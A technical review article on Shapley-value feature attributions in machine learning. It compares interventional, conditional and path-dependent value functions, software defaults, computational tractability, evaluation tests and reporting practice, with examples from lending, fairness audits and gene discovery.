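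The saving comes from ignoring most orders, so the result depends on the tree. For $f = x_1x_2x_3$, feature 3 gets 1/2 if features 1 and 2 are paired, but only 1/4 if it is paired with one of them. In *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026) argue that how an image is divided is critical. They find that common methods of dividing it, including rectangular grids, violate properties needed for consistent groups at different levels, and they propose a division that follows the image's content more closely.

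### Stability when a model is retrained

Miroshnikov and colleagues worked at Discover, a US lender, and wanted explanations that would not change much when a company replaced a model with one that made similar predictions. For conditional Shapley values, they prove that

$$\sum_i \mathbb{E}\left[(\phi_i(f_1, X) - \phi_i(f_2, X))^2\right] \le \mathbb{E}\left[(f_1(X) - f_2(X))^2\right].$$

Averaged over the population, the attributions therefore differ no more than the predictions do. This is not guaranteed for interventional attributions of single features when the features are dependent. But if the groups are independent and each is treated as one player, both value functions give the same attributions, so the interventional ones are just as stable.

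They tested this on simulated data in which $x_1$ and $x_2$ were nearly proportional, $x_3$ was independent of both, and the outcome was $3x_2x_3$ plus a little noise. They trained two kinds of boosted trees on 25,000 records. One model hardly used $x_1$, while the other relied on it heavily. The models' predictions had a root-mean-square difference of about 0.09, but their interventional attributions for $x_1$ and $x_2$ differed by 0.181 and 0.186. When $x_1$ and $x_2$ were grouped, the group's attributions differed by only 0.052. The paper gives a difference of 0.49 for $x_3$, probably a misprint for 0.049, since the theorem limits the difference to about 0.09.

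The group's total is stable under the Owen value, but its split between $x_1$ and $x_2$ can still differ between two models that use these features differently. A bank that retrains its model could therefore give a consistent account of how much a customer's debts mattered, but might name a different debt measure.

### Cohort Shapley

Groups of similar people can also replace the invented inputs that the interventional function uses. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2019), in *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement*, define $v(S)$ as the average prediction over real records that are similar to the case on every feature in $S$:

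$$v(S) = \frac{1}{|C(S)|}\sum_{j \in C(S)} f(x_j).$$

The set $C(S)$ is called a cohort. It contains all the records when nothing is known and shrinks as features become known. It is never empty because it always includes the case itself. The method uses only the predictions for existing records, so it can't produce a 20-year-old with 30 years in work. An auditor can also apply the method to a secret model whose past predictions are available.

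Cohort Shapley is a version of the conditional value function that counts near matches as matches. A match on a yes-or-no feature can mean that the values are equal, but for a feature such as income, someone has to decide how close two values must be to match.

Four applicants are enough to show how much the tolerance matters. A model predicts default from income alone.

| Applicant | Income | Age | Predicted risk |
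|---|---|---|---|
| A | \$30,000 | 25 | 0.40 |
| B | \$40,000 | 60 | 0.30 |
| C | \$50,000 | 30 | 0.20 |
| D | \$60,000 | 50 | 0.10 |

The average prediction is 0.25. To explain applicant A's prediction, we count ages within ten years as similar and vary the tolerance for income.

| Income tolerance | Income's attribution | Age's attribution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| \$5,000 | 0.125 | 0.025 | 0.15 |
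| \$10,000 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.15 |
| \$20,000 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| \$30,000 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.05 |

With the widest tolerance, everyone counts as having a similar income, so income gets no credit even though it is the only feature the model uses. The total also falls from 0.15 to 0.05, because C still counts as similar to A when both features are known. With exact matching, each applicant is unique on either feature, so income and age get 0.075 each, although the model doesn't use age.

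Mase and colleagues want subject experts to set the tolerances. In an example with Boston house prices, they set each feature's tolerance to a tenth of the distance between its 5th and 95th percentiles. In *Variable importance without impossible data* (2022), they acknowledge that choosing a similarity rule is a burden, but prefer it to estimating the conditional distribution with another opaque model. People can discuss what counts as a similar age or income one feature at a time, which is harder with the weights of a neural network.

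When tolerances are narrow and there are many features, few records are similar to the case on all of them. Suppose a tenth of applicants are similar to the case on each feature, and the features are independent. Among 10,000 applicants, we would expect only one to be similar on all of any four features. Once the case is alone in its cohort, adding more features changes nothing, so the attributions depend almost entirely on the first few features added in each ordering.

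### Credit for unused features in a cohort

Using only real records can still give credit to a feature the model ignores. Mase and colleagues illustrate this with three yes-or-no features and the model $f = x_1 - 2x_2$, which ignores $x_3$. If all eight combinations are equally common, $x_3$ has an attribution of zero at $(0,0,0)$. If $(1,1,0)$ is impossible and the other seven are equally common, the average prediction is $-3/7$ overall but $-1/3$ among records with $x_3 = 0$. Learning that $x_3 = 0$ first therefore raises the average by 2/21, while learning it later changes nothing. Since $x_3$ comes first in a third of the possible orders, its attribution is 2/63, or about 0.03.

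The effect was much larger for one neighbourhood in the Boston data. Baseline Shapley, with the average neighbourhood as the baseline, gave the most credit to the crime rate and none to the share of land zoned for large lots, which the model hardly used. Cohort Shapley ranked the zoning feature among the three most important and the crime rate among the least important. Zoning got credit because areas with large lots tend to have fewer residents whom the dataset classes as lower status, and the model did use the share of such residents. Mase and colleagues attribute the high credit that baseline Shapley gave to crime to an unreliable prediction for an artificial neighbourhood unlike any in the data. They chose this case because it would produce such inputs, so it does not show how common the problem is.

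Mase and colleagues consider this an advantage in fairness audits. They studied COMPAS, a proprietary score that is used to predict whether defendants will reoffend and does not use race. Their data covered 5,278 Black and White defendants in Florida. Race had a positive attribution in the prediction for every Black defendant and a negative one for every White defendant.

They also explained the prediction error, defined as actual minus predicted reoffending. The average attribution of race was −0.036 for Black defendants and 0.054 for White defendants, which means that Black defendants reoffended less than predicted and White defendants more. The average errors were −0.035 and 0.054, so a simple comparison of the groups gives almost the same result. Cohort Shapley adds an estimate for each defendant. The researchers caution that these data are probably inadequate for judging COMPAS itself.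 In their earlier paper, they warn that a large attribution for a protected feature does not prove redlining and needs further investigation.

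## What common software computes and what it costs

Analysts often choose a value function by accepting their software's default. Defaults differ between packages, and in the most popular package the default also depends on whether the analyst passes background data.

### SHAP

SHAP, the Python package that grew out of Lundberg and Lee's paper, has separate explainers for different kinds of model. The kernel explainer works with any model and computes interventional attributions. According to SHAP's documentation, the user has to supply a background dataset. If that dataset has a single row, the result is Baseline Shapley.

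By default, the kernel explainer evaluates $2M + 2{,}048$ coalitions for each prediction. With $M = 20$ features and 100 background records, one explanation requires 2,088 coalitions and 208,800 model outputs. Since version 0.47, the explainer has also selected only the ten most influential features by default. A feature that the model uses may therefore receive a value of zero because it is not among those ten.

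The linear explainer also gives interventional attributions when the user passes only a table of background data. To get conditional attributions, the user has to select the Impute masker option, which assumes Gaussian features and uses the matrix method described earlier for linear models. SHAP's documentation describes the interventional choice as "true to the model" and the conditional one as "true to the data".

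According to SHAP's current documentation, the tree explainer defaults to "auto", which gives interventional attributions if the user supplies background data and path-dependent ones otherwise. Path-dependent attributions are a third kind, which the next part of this section explains. Gnasso's description of the interventional function as the default is therefore correct only for users who pass background data. A paper that reports "SHAP values with default settings" for a tree model leaves the value function unclear unless it also says what background data, if any, the researchers passed.

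The "auto" setting dates from version 0.47, but *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) had already described the interventional mode as the default for anyone who supplied a reference dataset. The notes for the 0.53.0 release candidate list no change to this default. Version 0.52.0, from May 2026, added a log message that appears when the software has reduced the user's background data to a smaller sample.

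By default, the tree explainer works on the model's raw output, which for an XGBoost classifier is the log-odds. It can explain probabilities only in interventional mode.

### shapr and shapiq

Olsen explains that the R package shapr, by contrast, computes conditional attributions by default and also offers interventional, causal and asymmetric ones. Asymmetric attributions use only the orders in which causes come before effects. The user still has to choose how to estimate the conditional distribution, and one option, "independence", turns the conditional calculation into the interventional one.

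The Python package shapiq computes interactions as well as attributions. Its tree explainer is path-dependent by default. The interventional mode needs a reference dataset, according to shapiq's documentation. For other models on tabular data, shapiq offers several ways to fill in absent features, including a baseline, background records and estimated conditional distributions. The interventional option draws 100 background records by default and keeps each record whole. The conditional option trains a boosted-tree model for each feature.

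| Software | Default attributions | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, kernel explainer | interventional | single baseline |
| SHAP, linear explainer | interventional | conditional, assuming Gaussian features |
| SHAP, tree explainer with background data | interventional | path-dependent |
| SHAP, tree explainer without background data | path-dependent | none without adding data |
| shapr | conditional | interventional, causal, asymmetric |
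| shapiq, tree explainer | path-dependent | interventional |

### Path-dependent TreeSHAP on a small tree

A trained decision tree usually stores how many training records reached each node. Path-dependent TreeSHAP uses these counts instead of background data. To compute $v(S)$, it moves down the tree, following the branch that matches the person's value whenever a node tests a known feature. If the feature is absent, it follows both branches and averages the results, weighting each branch by the share of the node's training records that took it.

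*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two features. The trees test only whether each feature is low or high, so we can treat each feature as having just those two values.

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Share of records | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | 33% | 2.03 |
| high | low | 1% | 2.03 |
| low | high | 27% | 1 |
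| high | high | 39% | 2 |

Two different trees compute this function. Tree A tests feature 2 first, returns 2.03 if it is low, and tests feature 1 only if feature 2 is high. Tree B tests feature 1 first and then feature 2 in both branches. We want to explain the prediction of 1 for someone with a low feature 1 and a high feature 2. The average prediction is 1.74.

Suppose only feature 2 is known. In tree A, we follow the "high" branch to the test of feature 1, where 27 of every 66 records went to the low side and 39 to the high side. The weighted average is $(27 \times 1 + 39 \times 2)/66 = 1.59$. This is the conditional value, because every record counted at that node has a high value of feature 2.

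Now suppose only feature 1 is known. Tree A tests feature 2 first, where 34 per cent of all records went one way and 66 per cent the other, so the average is $0.34 \times 2.03 + 0.66 \times 1 = 1.35$, which is the interventional value. This average doesn't reflect that 55 per cent of people with a low feature 1 also have a low feature 2, because the counts at the top of the tree cover everyone. Tree B tests the features in the other order, so it gives the conditional value when feature 1 is known and the interventional value when feature 2 is known.

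| Method | $v$, only feature 1 known | $v$, only feature 2 known | $\phi_1$ | $\phi_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| interventional | 1.35 | 1.40 | −0.395 | −0.345 |
| conditional | 1.57 | 1.59 | −0.382 | −0.358 |
| path-dependent, tree A | 1.35 | 1.59 | −0.490 | −0.250 |
| path-dependent, tree B | 1.57 | 1.40 | −0.287 | −0.453 |

The interventional and conditional attributions nearly agree here, and both give feature 1 slightly more credit than feature 2. The path-dependent attributions fall outside the range of these two. Tree A gives feature 1 almost twice as much credit as feature 2, while tree B ranks feature 2 first. More training data would not change this, because the shares in the table would stay the same.

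Filom and colleagues chose the numbers so that the first split reduces the variance of the outcome by almost the same amount in both trees. A training algorithm could therefore easily produce either tree, and the top-ranked feature for the 27 per cent of people in this cell would depend on which one it produced.

This happens because the counts at a node depend on the tests above it but ignore known features that the tree tests further down. *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) calls this the path dependency problem. The method was meant to estimate conditional attributions, but *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) also gives a counterexample in which it fails. If the features are independent, the counts further down contain no extra information, and the path-dependent attributions equal the interventional ones.

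In the copied-coin example, two trees that both output the first coin can have different path-dependent attributions. When both coins show 1, a tree that tests only the first coin gives $(1/2, 0)$, the interventional answer. A tree that tests the second coin and then the first gives $(1/4, 1/4)$, the conditional answer.

Path-dependent attributions are always zero for a feature that appears nowhere in the trees. An auditor who hopes to detect proxies by adding an excluded protected attribute to the list of features will therefore learn nothing from these attributions. The method is fast, however, and needs no data beyond the model itself.

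### The cost of interventional attributions

The interventional function needs only a background sample and repeated runs of the model. For tree models, the software can avoid most of these runs. The attributions for a sum of trees are the sums of the attributions for each tree, and under the interventional function a tree gives zero to every feature it does not test. If a model has 100 features but each tree uses at most six, the calculation for one tree involves at most $2^6 = 64$ coalitions instead of $2^{100}$. The conditional function does not allow this shortcut, because under it a tree can give a nonzero attribution to a feature it does not test.

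The running time of interventional TreeSHAP is proportional to the number of trees, the number of leaves per tree and the background sample size. In the path-dependent version, the square of the tree's depth replaces the sample size. With 500 trees of 64 leaves and depth six, and 1,000 background records, the interventional version takes about 32 million steps and the path-dependent version about 1.2 million, ignoring constant factors. SHAP's recommended background sample is 100 to 1,000 records, which limits the running time but leaves the sampling error described earlier.

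Filom and colleagues avoided this trade-off for CatBoost, whose trees use the same test at every node on a level. All inputs that reach the same leaf of such a tree get the same interventional attributions from it, so one can compute them for every leaf in advance and store them in tables. The leaf counts from training replace the background sample, so the results reflect all the training data. In the example above, preparing the tables would take about 140 million steps, and each explanation would then take about 3,000.

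### Which models allow exact calculation

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Checking every coalition takes time that grows faster than this, because the number of coalitions doubles with each added feature.

Van den Broeck and colleagues studied the conditional function. When features are independent, they prove that computing all the Shapley values is as hard as computing the model's average output, and no harder. For yes-or-no features, the proof fixes the feature of interest and writes $V_k$ for the sum of $v(S)$ over all coalitions of $k$ other features. If each of the other features matches the person's value with probability $p$, we raise that probability to $(p+z)/(1+z)$ and call the model's new average output $E_z$. Then

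$$\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z^k V_k = (1+z)^{M-1} E_z.$$

Computing $E_z$ for $M$ different values of $z$ gives $M$ equations, which we can solve for the $M$ sums. Repeating this with the feature of interest fixed at its other value gives the remaining terms in Shapley's formula. The average output is easy to compute for linear regression and decision trees, so their Shapley values are tractable too. The average output is hard to compute for logistic regression, even when the features are independent.

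Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that when features are dependent, conditional attributions are hard to compute, even for very simple models and even when the distribution is just a finite dataset. Therefore, unless P = NP, no modification of TreeSHAP can compute exact conditional attributions for decision trees in polynomial time.

*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) compares the two value functions. For dependent features, it uses hidden Markov models, a family of distributions that includes the empirical distribution of every finite dataset.

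| Model | Independent features, either function | Dependent features, interventional | Dependent features, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear regression, decision trees, sums of trees | tractable | tractable | hard |
| tree ensembles that take a vote | hard | hard | hard |
| neural networks with sigmoid units | hard | hard | hard |

The choice of value function therefore affects tractability only for the models in the first row. These include boosted trees such as XGBoost when the output being explained is the raw score, which is SHAP's default, because that score is a sum over trees.

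Shapley values are harder to compute for a majority vote of trees than for a sum of trees, because a vote can encode a logical formula. Suppose the formula has $m$ conditions that must all hold. Marzouk and colleagues build one tree for each condition, which votes 1 if the condition holds and an extra feature is switched on. They then add $m-1$ trees that always vote 0, so the majority is 1 only if all $m$ conditions hold and the extra feature is on. If the input is all ones and the baseline all zeros, each coalition represents one way of setting the formula's variables to true or false. The extra feature gets a positive attribution exactly when some setting satisfies the formula. Deciding whether such a setting exists is a standard NP-complete problem, so even Baseline Shapley, the simplest of the three methods, is hard to compute for these models.

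These results concern exact answers, but analysts can usually accept approximate ones. With a finite dataset, a single conditional $v(S)$ is easy to compute by averaging over the matching records. Summing over exponentially many coalitions is hard, but averaging over a random sample of feature orders gives a good estimate without the full sum. For most real datasets, estimating the distribution is the larger obstacle to conditional attributions.

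### The cost of conditional attributions

The conditional function needs a different distribution, or a different average, for each coalition. Excluding the empty and full coalitions, there are 254 to estimate with eight features and more than a million with 20. The computation can still be quick for a small problem. Olsen used shapr to explain 144 predictions of daily bicycle rentals from seven features. The Gaussian method took 6.6 seconds, boosted-tree regressions 7.4 seconds and a more flexible tree-based method 34 seconds, with similar accuracy. In each case, shapr sampled fewer than 50 of the 128 coalitions.

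Fitting a separate regression for each coalition is one of the most accurate approaches, but training a neural network for every coalition has usually taken too long. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) avoids this training by using TabPFN, a network already trained on more than 100 million synthetic datasets. TabPFN takes a table of examples as part of its input and predicts new rows without retraining, so switching coalitions only requires giving it different columns.

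In most of Olsen and Christensen's tests on simulated and real data, TabPFN gave the most accurate estimates, and in the rest it was only slightly worse than the best method and much faster. Methods that assumed a Gaussian or similar distribution did better when the simulated data were Gaussian, but their accuracy fell noticeably when the data followed another distribution. TabPFN reduces the computation needed for each coalition but not the number of coalitions, and Olsen and Christensen used only datasets with few enough features to evaluate every coalition.

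## Tests of which value function serves which purpose

A fair test of the two value functions has to start from the explanation's purpose. Chen and colleagues argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice depends on the application. To support this, they compared the two functions on a lending task, where the interventional function did better, and on a biological task, where the conditional function did better.

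### Lowering an applicant's predicted risk

A rejected loan applicant may want to know what to change to get a loan. Chen and colleagues reasoned that the explanation should then be of the lender's own model. They trained a logistic regression on LendingClub data to predict default and ranked each applicant's features by both kinds of attribution. Following each ranking, they replaced up to ten feature values with their population means, one at a time, and recorded the predicted log-odds of default after each change. The log-odds fell much further with the interventional ranking.

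The interventional ranking could hardly have lost. In a logistic regression, the log-odds are a linear function of the features:

$$f(x) = b_0 + \sum_i b_ix_i.$$

Setting feature $i$ to its mean therefore lowers the log-odds by $b_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, which is the feature's interventional attribution. After several changes, the total reduction is the sum of the attributions of the features changed so far. Changing features in descending order of attribution thus gives the largest possible total reduction at every step.

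A small example shows how the conditional ranking does worse when the test sets features to their means. Suppose the log-odds are $2x_1$ and the model does not use a second feature, $x_2$. Both features are standardised and Gaussian, with a correlation of 0.8, and the applicant has the values $(1, 2)$. The conditional attributions are 0.4 and 1.6, so the unused feature ranks first. Setting $x_2$ to its mean leaves the log-odds unchanged, while setting $x_1$ to its mean lowers them by 2.

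The experiment shows that the gap is large on real loan data, but it is weaker evidence of what would help an applicant. The features included age, which applicants cannot set to the average, and a lower predicted risk may still be too high for approval.

### Finding the genes behind a drug response

In the biological task, the model is only a means of learning about the world. Researchers measure the activity of many genes in patients' cells, fit a model that predicts how the cells respond to a drug, and use the model to choose genes for further study. Chen and colleagues used real measurements of 1,000 genes from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, but simulated the drug response so that they would know which genes determined it. They picked 40 genes at random and defined the response as the sum of those genes' activity plus noise. They fitted a lasso and ranked the genes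 by their average absolute attribution.

The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the interventional one at each position in the list. Both did better than a random order, which would put about four of the 40 in the first 100 places.

The advantage comes from how the lasso treats correlated genes. Suppose gene A affects the response and gene B does not, but the two have a correlation of 0.9 and the lasso happens to keep B and drop A. If B has a coefficient of 1 and both genes are standardised and Gaussian, their average absolute attributions are as follows.

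| | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| gene A (affects the response) | 0 | 0.36 |
| gene B (used by the model) | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The interventional ranking ranks A equal to every other gene the lasso dropped, while the conditional ranking places it close behind B. The conditional ranking would also raise other genes that merely correlate with B, so spreading credit helps only if it lifts enough of the right genes, as it did in this experiment.

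Chen and colleagues got a similar improvement without conditional attributions by replacing the lasso with an elastic net, whose additional penalty on squared coefficients spreads weight among correlated genes. The elastic net's interventional attributions recovered more of the 40 genes than the lasso's did. Tuning and fitting the elastic net took seconds, compared with six hours for the conditional attributions.

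This weakens the link between scientific discovery and the conditional function. The benefit came from sharing credit among correlated genes, which either the attribution method or the model can do. Chen and colleagues leave open which approach works better for nonlinear models. Their simulated response was also unusually simple, because it was a plain sum of genes that were all in the dataset. With real patients, an unmeasured cause could affect both a gene and the response, and neither ranking would reveal it. Ranking the genes by their correlation with the response, which needs no model, would be another useful comparison.

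### Tests with a built-in winner

The lending result is part of a wider pattern. In the experiments described earlier, Janzing and colleagues used interventional attributions as the ground truth, Aas and colleagues used conditional ones, and each group's preferred value function scored better. Swapping the ground truths would probably have reversed both results. Such experiments can compare estimators of an agreed target but can't show which target is right.

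Tests without an answer key can have the same problem. A common one, the deletion test, removes the features with the highest attributions and measures how quickly the output falls. Sarpong and Commey point out that the result depends on what replaces the removed values. A researcher therefore has to choose a way of removing features before testing rival ways of removing them. The lending experiment was a deletion test that replaced the removed values with population means, and that choice favoured the interventional function.

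Retraining the model after each removal avoids unrealistic inputs. Sarpong and Commey describe one such test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), as one of the more defensible measures of whether attributions are accurate. But it can favour the conditional function. Suppose a model uses feature A, ignores an exact copy B, and uses an independent feature C to a lesser extent. The average attribution sizes for A, B and C are 6, 0 and 2 with the interventional function, and 3, 3 and 2 with the conditional function. Removing the top two features by the interventional ranking removes A and C, and a retrained model can use B in place of A. Removing the top two by the conditional ranking removes both A and B, so the retrained model loses all their information and its accuracy falls further. ROAR therefore gives better scores to rankings that find every source of the information, which is a different task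 from finding the inputs that the original model uses.

The gene experiment is more informative because Chen and colleagues fixed the list of 40 genes before computing any attributions, so the correct answers did not come from either value function. The outlier test by Frye and colleagues has the same strength because they knew which five features they had altered. Each result applies only to its own task, so success at finding genes gives no reason to expect success at finding errors in a program.

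### An experiment with people reviewing cases

Most of these tests leave out the people who read the explanations. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, by researchers at the University of Porto and the fraud-detection software company Feedzai, compared eight versions of Shapley values on five datasets covering maternal health, German credit records, home-equity loans, income and card fraud. The 37 participants, including five professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews.

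For each case, participants saw the model's risk score and, except in a control condition, a bar chart of the four largest attributions with short written reasons. They decided whether the case was a risk, said how confident they were, and rated the explanation as clear or confusing. The layout stayed the same, so only the content of the explanation varied. The researchers used a statistical model to adjust for case difficulty and reviewer experience.

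The table gives odds ratios for five of the eight versions. The ratios for accuracy and confidence compare each version with no explanation, so 1 means no difference. The ratios for clarity compare each version with the average explanation.

| Attributions shown | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| interventional | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| conditional | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| product of marginals | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
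| mean baseline | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| zero baseline | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |

None of the eight versions reliably improved accuracy. Conditional attributions raised the odds of reporting greater confidence by 58 per cent, and product-of-marginals attributions raised the odds of a "clear" rating by 52 per cent. The interventional and conditional functions had almost the same clarity scores.

The researchers warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too readily, because confidence rose while accuracy did not. The warning is reasonable, but the accuracy estimates are imprecise. For conditional attributions, the reported standard error implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.68 to 1.44, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit or harm. The rise in confidence also does not show that people find realistic inputs more convincing, because a mean baseline,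 which ignores correlation, raised confidence almost as much.

The conditional attributions in this study were also approximate. The researchers gave more weight to similar records instead of fitting a full model of how the features depend on one another. They then trained a neural network to predict the resulting attributions quickly. On average, the network's top feature matched that of the slower calculation in 63 per cent of cases for the conditional function and 80 per cent for the interventional one. Participants may therefore have reacted partly to estimation errors.

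Five of the seven authors worked at Feedzai, whose business shaped the study. The researchers left out causal attributions and those that use a learned model of the data because fraud systems need answers within milliseconds. The fraud dataset is private, but the researchers released the records of the reviews. Their main result does little to promote explanations, which makes a commercial bias in favor of explanations less likely.

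The study also casts doubt on automatic scores as a substitute for asking people. The interventional and conditional functions both scored 0.16 on a deletion test, and they scored 0.75 and 0.77 on the reverse test, which adds features back. Neither these scores nor other common ones predicted greater clarity or confidence. Explanations that concentrated credit on a few features were associated with lower confidence, although researchers often assume such explanations are easier to use.

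### Matching the function to the purpose

Explanations have uses besides reviewing fraud cases. In *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, Chen and colleagues reduce the common uses to two: understanding how a model calculates its output, which suits the interventional function, and what information the model depends on, which suits the conditional function. Five practical purposes fit this division to different degrees.

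| Purpose | Question | Suitable value function |
|---|---|---|
| debugging | Which inputs does the program respond to? | interventional |
| contesting a decision | Which entries on the form led to this result? | interventional |
| recourse | What could this person do to get a different result? | neither is enough |
| scientific discovery | Which features carry information about the outcome? | conditional, or interventional with a model that shares weight |
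| bias audit | Is the output related to a protected attribute, and how? | interventional for direct use, conditional for association |

For debugging, the main advantage of the interventional function is that it separates correlated inputs. Suppose a hospital starts recording weight in pounds instead of kilograms, while another system still supplies the correct body mass index. A model that uses only body mass index will keep working. An engineer can infer this from the interventional attribution of zero for weight, but might conclude from the conditional attribution that the change has broken the model.

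Someone contesting a decision needs the same kind of information, because disputing an entry that the model does not use wastes effort. But even an interventional attribution does not measure the effect of correcting an entry. Suppose a lender rejects anyone with a default on either of two credit files, and an applicant has a default on both. With a clean record as the baseline, each file gets half the attribution for the rejection. If one default is a mistake, correcting it does not change the decision, because the other is still enough for a rejection. The lender can check the effect of a correction by running the model again with the corrected entry.

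Recourse requires still more, because the applicant needs to know how much to change and whether the advice will last. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* discusses a more direct tool, the counterfactual explanation, which gives a similar input that would have received a different decision. In its example, a bank tells a rejected 32-year-old with \$4,000 in an account to increase the balance to \$14,000. An applicant who saves \$5,000 a year reaches that balance at 34, when the model may treat them differently because of their age. The bank should therefore state the range of ages and other values for which its advice holds. Advice about real-life changes also requires causal knowledge.

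In scientific discovery, it would be a serious mistake to give an informative gene zero credit just because one fitted model dropped it. This is the strongest case for sharing credit. However, researchers can rarely check conditional attributions because, as Chen and colleagues note, the true conditional expectations are unknown except in very simple cases, such as simulated Gaussian data. A high rank is therefore a reason to test a gene in the laboratory, not evidence that it causes the response.

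A bias audit may use both value functions, but neither distinguishes a harmful proxy from a legitimate cause, as the earlier example of two lenders showed.

Sarpong and Commey recommend interventional TreeSHAP as the default for tabular data. They also recommend discussing conditional attributions when features are structurally related, such as when one column is calculated from another. This advice is sensible for a bank explaining its own model, but less so for a biologist who uses a model only to choose which genes to study.

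Short descriptions of the value functions can also lead people to choose the wrong one. *DynSHAP* (2026), a method for explaining survival predictions that change over time, describes conditional attributions as predictions for "a realistic sample with the intervened feature value", which blurs the difference between observing a value and setting it.

### What a report should disclose

Readers can't rely on convention to know which value function was used. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) describes the interventional function as dominant in recent work, while Olsen and Christensen, writing in the same month, describe the conditional one as standard. Sarpong and Commey conclude that a Shapley value reported for correlated features is underdetermined unless the researcher names the value function.

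The paper proposes a ten-item checklist covering the model, the value function, the reference data, the sampling method and known weaknesses. The checklist has no separate item for the purpose of the explanation, which belongs at the top because the other choices depend on it. The table below adapts the paper's example of a credit-risk model.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| purpose | to show a rejected applicant which entries counted most |
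| output explained | predicted probability of default |
| features | 14 columns, none of them grouped |
| value function | interventional |
| background data | 1,000 records drawn at random from the training data |
| calculation | TreeSHAP, with the software version and settings |
| uncertainty | how much the attributions vary with a new background sample |
| strong correlations | income and debt-to-income ratio, 0.71 |

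The uncertainty row differs from the one in the original example, which reports an exact calculation with no sampling error. The calculation is exact only for the background sample that TreeSHAP receives. If the lender plans to retrain the model, it should also report how much the attributions change between training runs.

Conditional attributions need more detail because they depend on a second model, which estimates how the features are related. A report should name this estimator and give its error on held-out data. Results from a second estimator would also help, since a low error does not guarantee correct attributions. If the two estimators give a feature different attributions, the reader knows not to rely on them.

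Disclosure also helps when two explanations of the same prediction conflict. Sarpong and Commey suggest first checking that both explain the same output in terms of the same features, then comparing their value functions and baselines, and then measuring the approximation error of each. Only a difference that remains after these checks is a real disagreement between methods.

Technical details alone won't prevent people from misreading attributions. Sarpong and Commey found published papers that treat an attribution as the amount the prediction would change if the feature rose by one unit. In the earlier credit model, one applicant's missed payments had an attribution of 0.06, but another missed payment would change the prediction by only 0.02, so this reading would triple the true effect.

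A chart of many people's attributions can mislead too. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* plots the interventional attributions of age in a heart disease model for one patient and the 50 most similar patients. The attributions tend to rise with age, which suggests that the model would predict a higher risk if the patient were older. But increasing only this patient's age lowered the predicted risk. This mismatch can arise because the attributions of other features can also depend on age, and the chart leaves those out. It can't arise in an additive model.

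The paper proposes that providers supply an "explanation card" with each explanation. For Shapley values, the card shows the attributions for similar people and the largest and smallest changes in the prediction when one feature varies. If these limits are far apart, the card includes a warning not to use the chart to predict the effect of a change. The company that built the system then does the work of interpretation instead of the doctor or applicant.

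The authors argue that such cards could help companies comply with the European Union's AI Act. Article 13 requires systems the Act classes as high-risk to come with instructions that let the organisations using them interpret the output. As amended, the Act applies this requirement to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to systems built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to a clear and meaningful explanation. A list of SHAP values with no explanation of what they measure would be unlikely to meet either standard.
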